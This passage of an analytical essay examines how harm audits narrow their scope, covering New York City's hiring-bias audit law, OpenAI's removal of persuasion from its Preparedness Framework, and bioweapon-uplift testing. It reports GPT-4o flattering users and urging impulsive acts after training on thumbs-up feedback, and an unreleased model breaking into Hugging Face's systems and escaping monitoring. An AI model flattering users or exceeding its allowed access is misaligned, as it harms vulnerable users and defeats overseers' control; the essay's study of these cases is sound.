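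Many tools give scores rather than a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This is an odd choice, since few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each land above the median, but nine of the ten highest scorers are men. The audit ratio is 1, but if an employer interviews only the top ten, the ratio for its actual decision is 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues raise the same objection and want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

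### How the scope shrank

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's final rule, of April 2023, limited this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the software's score and the interview equal weight therefore falls outside the law. Two employers can use the same product when only one is required to have it audited, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to approach is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

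Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), some of whom had signed comments themselves, analysed the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making, in January 2023, in *Auditing Work*. Companies that sell hiring tools lobbied for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit. Civil society groups wanted the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. One local coalition opposed the whole law because it covered only hiring decisions, but not software that assigns work or disciplines staff.

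The department rejected one hiring platform's proposal to let a company's internal team do the audit, and the final rule requires an independent auditor. The department also slightly widened its definition of machine learning, but the definition still leaves out a formula whose weights a manager sets by hand, even if the manager chose them in order to discriminate.

The required audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, which larger American employers already report to the federal government. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues as evidence that industry lobbying shaped this limit too. But the council had set the list of traits in the statute 14 months before the comments that Groves and colleagues analysed, so lobbying over the rule can at most explain why the department didn't add more traits.

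Local Law 144 does not require audits to test for age bias, but it allows them to, since the statute says an audit must "include but not be limited to" the listed categories. The department added no further traits, and almost every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required ones. The multitask model would predict this, because auditors did the work that earned compliance. Age bias in hiring software was already a known problem. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias to end in a settlement with the federal regulator, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

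The final rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exclusion after the second round of comments. Its notice lists the kinds of commenters, including employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups, but does not identify who asked for the change. The exclusion has a fair statistical justification, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's other model audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

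But those 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit the only warning in the table. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and publish the group's selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the missing ratio. Worse, the threshold is a share of the data rather than a number of people. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 15,000, which is large enough for a reliable ratio.

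The audit doesn't test whether a tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. A tool that ranked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 and score very well. Groves and colleagues report no dispute about this in the comments. Under discrimination law, the issue comes up only after a disparity has appeared. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose AI system has a discriminatory impact can face liability unless it can show that the tool is job related.

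### What employers published

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic count of posted audits about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so about 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The count doesn't establish how many of the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or done the audit and withheld it because it disliked the result. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

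They also point out that not publishing an audit can be cheaper. A year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff start a much larger discrimination case. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some other employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on the people who took over the screening, and no law requires an audit of them.

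Gerchick and colleagues built the larger collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it, starting when enforcement began, because the city keeps no central register. They searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and used each audit they found to look for others by the same auditor. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they had done so, and they had to drop it. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. (One report can cover several tools or jobs.)

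In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

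The reported ratios may also be wrong, because applicants often decline to state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If $n$ known members of a group applied, the tool selected $s$ of them, and $x$ further applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

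$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le \text{selection rate}\le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower end applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so a reported ratio of 0.8 gives the reader very little information.

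In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption behind this worst case is unlikely to hold. The figure falls to 28% if applicants with missing data have the same mix of race and sex as the others. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many applicants with missing data the tool selected, but the rules don't require it.

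Some audits did not measure a tool's real decisions. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Companies still made confident claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

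### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by ringing 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller learned that the right place to complain was the employer who had allegedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits.)

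The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

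The word "potential" matters because the companies might have had good answers. But the sample probably makes employers as a whole look more compliant than they are. The 32 companies came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool but posted no audit could not have been on those lists.

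The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The first point is weak because three quarters of test complaints were misrouted. Wright and colleagues partly excuse the department because they read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow proactive enforcement. They seem to be right, since the statute doesn't restrict the department to complaints and the review of 32 companies was itself proactive. But forcing an employer to reveal how it uses a tool may be harder than reading its website.

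Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, technical advice from the city's experts and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found, so the true number of violations may never be known.

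In 2026 the city strengthened the department that enforces Local Law 144, but it does not appear to have amended the law or announced a penalty under it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner (Sam Levine), a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, which should favour enforcement of Local Law 144. In August, however, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the reforms in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* as something the department might do. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' audits.

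### Narrow scope or weak enforcement?

Better enforcement would have caught some of the missed harms, but for others even a perfect inspector would have needed different rules.

| Missed harm | Main cause | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias by age, disability or pregnancy | Scope | A longer list of traits |
| Bias among the few top scorers an employer interviews | Scope | A test at the employer's real cut-off |
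| Rejections by a tool that predicts nothing | Scope | A comparison with job performance |
| Bias in a tool that its employer wrongly treats as exempt | Both | A clearer definition and inspections |
| Bias hidden by a missing or defective audit | Enforcement | Inspections |

The largest gap is probably the tools that employers treat as exempt, rightly or wrongly. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all of that software scores people, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between those figures, but it would have to be far smaller to be reassuring. If the council had added disability and age to the audit and changed nothing else, the extra figures would have appeared in the same 44 reports.

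The city's Commission on Human Rights is responsible for bias by age or disability, since it enforces the law against discrimination and the department passes such claims on to it. But the Commission usually needs someone to complain, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. Audit figures would be useful evidence, but nobody has to produce them for age or disability. When a tool rejects good applicants from every group at random, the harm comes closer to being one that no agency is responsible for, because discrimination law does little about errors that create no disparity between groups.

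### Could the city have run a better audit?

A more ambitious audit might never have become law or, once passed, might have proved impossible to carry out. The impact ratio came from federal guidelines that employers' lawyers had known for decades, and anyone with a spreadsheet can compute it. City officials had to certify that the rules kept compliance costs as low as their purpose allowed. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that a mandatory standard metric was important, even if they had doubts about this one. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful in the pan" but has to come before the better ones.

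The record of the simple audit partly supports this defence. The department needed three versions of the rules, and auditors had to redo work when it switched the scoring test from the average to the median. Even then, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the definition. Auditors who did not agree on the denominator would presumably have struggled with a study of job performance, which needs years of data on the people hired and has no such data on the people rejected.

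The defence also holds for disability. American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, and the category includes conditions as different as deafness and dyslexia, so a single ratio would mean little. The defence is much weaker for age, because an auditor could use the same formula to compare applicants over and under 40. It does not justify letting employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, or the lack of a public register. A register would have cost the city little and saved the researchers hundreds of hours.

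Other states have not copied the audit so far. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI hiring decisions that have a discriminatory effect on any protected class, a far wider standard than New York's. But Cunningham and Witt mention no required audit there and report that the state has postponed its detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which borrows from New York's and takes effect in October 2027, replaces the bias audit with notices to applicants. Even a simple audit may be hard to get through a legislature, or New York's results may not have impressed legislators.

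## OpenAI's framework, persuasion and the flattering ChatGPT update

New York City told employers which bias to measure and how, but a company that writes its own safety framework can remove harms from the list it tests for. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list on 15 April 2025. Nine days later, it began rolling out a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. There is little evidence that removing persuasion caused the flattery.

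### Two versions of the framework

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework as a beta that December, with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to survive, copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It promised to release only models that scored medium or below with the safeguards in place.

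The persuasion scale compared a model's output with what people can produce. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a "medium" one matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model could sway a whole country, as a very gifted politician might. A "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Part of the worry was that a model can produce a good one-to-one argument for almost no money, while a person normally needs an afternoon to make one.

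OpenAI also wrote that its list was almost certainly incomplete. It told its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to look for "unknown unknowns" and to make the case for adding any new kind of catastrophe it found to the list. This was a catch-all duty, a requirement to look for serious risks beyond the named ones.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five lower-tier "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't promise to test at every release. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI also dropped the search for unknown unknowns, and instead promises to review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

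### Two harms and five criteria

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. OpenAI did not publish its assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the table applies the definitions to find where persuasion fails. It does the same for emotional dependence, in which a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, health or obligations.

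| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A traceable path from the ability to severe harm | Passes | Passes for one person, doubtful for thousands |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly passes | Failed in April 2025 |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly fails | Depends on how one counts |
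| Net new | Out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt at once, or impossible to put right | Probably fails | Mostly fails |

The definition of severe harm affects the coverage of persuasion most. In 2023 OpenAI justified its "high" risk level for persuasion by citing the threat to elections and democracy. But a stolen election may not kill anyone, and nobody can reliably estimate its financial cost. Under the 2025 definition, a model that quietly swung a national vote would count only if the winner then started a war or severely damaged the economy. OpenAI seems to have had this definition in mind when it excluded persuasion, because it mentions the definition in the same sentence.

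The definition does not specify whether separate injuries can be added together, which makes it hard to apply to emotional dependence. An engineered epidemic injures thousands of people in one event, whereas a chatbot would injure them in separate conversations.

Whether AI persuasion and emotional dependence are new harms is debatable. Propaganda is ancient, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or cost, and tireless personal argument with millions of people seems to qualify. Emotional dependence is less clearly new, since Replika and other companion chatbots already had devoted users by 2021.

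The last criterion excludes harms that people can repair once they notice them. A voter who believed a lie can learn the truth, and a company can alter a chatbot that makes people dependent. But emotional dependence can end in suicide, which is irreversible, so it meets this criterion if its worst outcome is counted.

Measurability differs from the other four criteria because whether a harm meets it depends partly on how much work people have already done to test for it. A harm without a test can't be a tracked category, so no release depends on testing for it. That makes building a test less urgent, and a year later there may still be none. Bioweapon help avoided this problem because specialists had already written tests for it. The criterion asks for tests of what a model is able to do, which put emotional dependence at a disadvantage because it develops over weeks and depends on how a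 model usually behaves.

The criterion still has a decent reason behind it, since nobody can check whether a company has respected a threshold that nobody can measure, and a bad test may be worse than none if it reassures people. But OpenAI created the research categories partly for risks that nobody can yet measure rigorously. It put nuclear weapons there while conceding that no one can fully study them outside classified settings. The lack of a good test may therefore explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, but not why it didn't make persuasion a research category.

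### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, assigns persuasion to other parts of the company's work: the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and mentions its support for state bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It defends the high bar for severity as a way to ensure the worst risks get enough attention, and notes that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

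These measures mostly deal with people who set out to manipulate others. OpenAI can close the account of a campaign manager who uses ChatGPT to write propaganda, for example. But if a lonely user talks to ChatGPT every night and it gradually encourages a terrible decision, nobody has broken the terms of service, so OpenAI has no reason to close an account.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected outside reactions. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian rule. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled by the pattern of companies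 lowering a risk's priority just as their systems approach it. An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to handle the problem through the terms of service, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. He has a point about ambiguity, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots were good at getting people to question conspiracy theories.

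The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made the most developed criticism. The only technical ground he found for excluding persuasion was the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which he thinks OpenAI applied wrongly. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing needed fixing, so a harm that seemed reversible would never be reversed. He also objects to OpenAI dropping unknown unknowns as a category. He considers revising the list once a new danger becomes known a completely different policy from including a category for unknown dangers from the start.

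The argument works for the superhuman persuader at the top of the old scale. It is much weaker for a model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist, because people regularly disagree with columnists.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis that is otherwise scathing about the company's record, accepts the removal of the persuasion category, with some remaining worry about deception and manipulation. It also welcomes the removal of the catch-all duty on unknown unknowns, arguing that the idea never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway. If that is right, the duty had offered little protection, and deleting it changed very little in practice.

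Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The threshold built on DeepMind's research into how AI systems manipulate people. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of thresholds in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier.

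DeepMind, a direct competitor also looking for severe harm, judged that manipulation was testable enough to include. That weakens the case that OpenAI had no choice, although DeepMind's category is narrower than its name suggests because it requires somebody to misuse the model. Nobody is misusing a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training, so that behavior might well fall outside DeepMind's category too.

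### The update of April 2025

Most of what outsiders know about the flattering update comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account published on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

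OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write many replies, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to like agreement, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In the days after the withdrawal, OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

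Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly used those results to track progress rather than to stop a release. In an A/B test, a small group of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

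Experienced staff also chatted with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for either.

So OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few testers, and it relied on the results, which it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake of the affair was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. That seems fair, though it is easier to say in hindsight. Testers who chat with every new version must often find that something feels slightly off, and a company that held back every version for such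 a remark would rarely release anything.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions. It started adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional trial phase for users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

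### Users in crisis, lawsuits and new tests

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (The groups overlap.)

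These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, so 0.15% is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week. If attachment to ChatGPT led to grave injury for one in 250 of those 750,000 people, the total would be 3,000, which is on the scale OpenAI uses to define severe harm. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may be far lower.

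The estimates count ChatGPT users in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got useful help. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it detects them can shift the results considerably. Even an accurate detector may flag more false cases than real ones, as can happen when screening for a rare disease.

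OpenAI already tested its models for suicide. Along with the estimates, it announced that it would also test all future models for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores, measured as the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules.

| Test | Version of 15 August 2025 | Version of 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
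| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health emergencies (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user states an intention | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The two new tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, so the company ran them on it afterwards. OpenAI built them from cases that its models were handling badly, and ordinary conversations went much better than the low scores suggest. The August version did fairly well in the self-harm rows, where OpenAI already had a test, but failed on half or more of the hard cases in the areas where it had none.

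Some of the improvement may be specific to the tests. The share of bad replies on emotional reliance fell by 95% between August and October. When clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations of the same kind, they found only 42% fewer undesirable replies. One would expect the reduction from GPT-4o to be the larger of the two, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had described GPT-5 as already better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance. The two comparisons used different conversations and judges, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Even so, 42% is probably the safer guide to the size of the improvement.

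By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* recounts that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide accused ChatGPT of encouraging him. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had combined several mental health cases into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged. The lawsuits may eventually show what the company knew and when, which can't be settled from its own accounts.

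Testing has since become more realistic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually, over one long conversation or several. ChatGPT can now keep short notes on earlier warning signs for a limited time. In long single conversations, OpenAI's changes improved the rate of safe replies by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. This work covers only those two dangers, so it leaves out users who slowly become dependent without mentioning self-harm.

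In September 2026 OpenAI released an open set of tests developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier tests in the field had concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about everyday conversations on stress or relationships. In October Common Sense Media, a child safety group, still called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

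OpenAI doesn't track the effect of models on mental health under its Preparedness Framework. Yet when its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised in December 2025 for a new Head of Preparedness to run the framework, he named that effect as one of the reasons.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework in response to cybersecurity risks. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed to be nearing the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises better monitoring, alignment and security, but nothing on persuasion or mental health. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that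 escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity had been a tracked category since 2023, so tracking a risk didn't guarantee that OpenAI would examine it well.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In September the company was still applying its existing framework, and *Path to Astra* used it to rate Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach a critical threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, from 2026, covers the risks named in new laws.

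### Would the old persuasion tests have caught it?

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to stop taking his medication, and it congratulates him on his courage. The reply does harm by agreeing with him, and it barely changes his mind. On its 2023 persuasion scale, OpenAI would have judged a model by its power to change people's minds, and a test that measured shifts in opinion would have scored this reply close to zero.

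The old tests were also meant to measure the most a model could do, so OpenAI planned to run them on versions with the safeguards removed and with special training for the misuse in question. The April update changed how the model usually behaved, probably without making it much better at arguing. OpenAI could also still release a model that scored "medium" on persuasion.

The tests probably would not have run at all. OpenAI checked for catastrophic risks only in models that might be at the frontier of ability, and this was a routine update to a model almost a year old. The second framework has a similar gap, since OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when it retrains a model that was below the "high" threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the reduced testing of retrained models the day after that framework came out.

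The timing also fits poorly with the causal explanation. OpenAI must have done much of the work on the update while persuasion was still a tracked category. The company had tracked persuasion for 16 months before dropping it, without adding a sycophancy test to its release process.

The list of tracked risks may still have drawn effort away from other harms. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since listed harms got formal tests that could stop a launch, while unlisted ones got informal checks by experienced staff. A wider list might have drawn more effort towards how ChatGPT treats its users. But OpenAI defined persuasion in terms of elections and propaganda, so the extra effort could easily have gone there instead.

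The wider release process was mostly at fault. OpenAI's own mandate covered sycophancy, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company narrowed its examination later, when it chose its tests, relied on whether users liked the result, and did not give anyone's unease the same weight as a failed test. Restoring persuasion to the framework would not have fixed any of these problems.

OpenAI had no release tests for emotional dependence or delusions until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The harm was foreseeable, since the Garante had raised the danger to emotionally fragile users when it blocked Replika in February 2023. A duty to search for emerging harms might have led OpenAI to find the problem sooner, but only if the duty covered harms well short of catastrophe.

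These harms don't necessarily belong in the Preparedness Framework, which exists for rare disasters and whose remedies include halting a model's development. A chatbot's manner can change with any small update, so it needs a quick test that staff run every time. The baseline tests of October 2025 are closer to that, although OpenAI did not say what score would stop a release. The company had promised in May 2025 to block launches over bad behaviour before it had a reliable way to tell when it should, and that August it launched GPT-5 without a test for emotional reliance.

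## Testing for help with biological weapons

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, it kept biological weapons, and its main competitors also test for them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI companies and governments both rank AI-assisted biological attacks among the most important emerging risks to study. Of all the harms in safety frameworks, CBRN weapons come closest to being covered by every framework, so they are a good case for examining how companies evaluate a harm they take very seriously.

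### Why companies chose it

The first reason is severity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its higher biological threshold at weapons that could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts. If a model added a one in 1,000 chance of a second event on that scale, the expected death toll would be 7,000. Very few of the other harms people worry about come close to that.

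The threat is also easy to define. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), set a threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. A tester can recruit people who fit that description and see how far they get. Anthropic also reasoned that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. It was less sure about computer security, because the skills that help an attacker also help a defender.

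Biodefence was already a profession, so companies could hire people who had spent their careers on the problem. Governments were interested too, and Anthropic wrote its policy partly to meet promises it made to the White House in 2023 and to a wider group of governments in 2024.

Anthropic chose its priorities partly through discussions with other companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. The resulting agreement is some evidence that the choice was right, but it would be stronger evidence if each company had reached it independently.

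### How testers measure uplift

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it a set of questions. One widely used set covers practical problems in virology, some with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report of test results released with the model in September, gives its score as 0.58. Human experts average 0.22. Testers no longer learn much from a test once every new model passes it easily, and small technical changes can reorder the models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the questions, Mythos 5 went from slightly below another model, Opus 5, to slightly above it. Anthropic does not consider either difference meaningful.

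In the second method, expert probing, specialists try to plan an attack using a version of the model with its refusals removed, then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few world-leading experts could offer. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Of three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. The chemists may have asked for different things, or one may have rated more strictly, but three people are too few to tell.

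Neither method measures uplift directly, because neither has a comparison group without the model. Measuring it directly requires a controlled trial that randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. All could use the internet, including YouTube. A randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off.

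The participants worked on five tasks, ranging from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, the participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions and attended 37 on average, for a total of roughly 22,600 laboratory hours across all participants. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

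The main measure was whether participants succeeded at all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. They did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above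 any single AI model.

The trial was too small for its main result to show that AI gives novices no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

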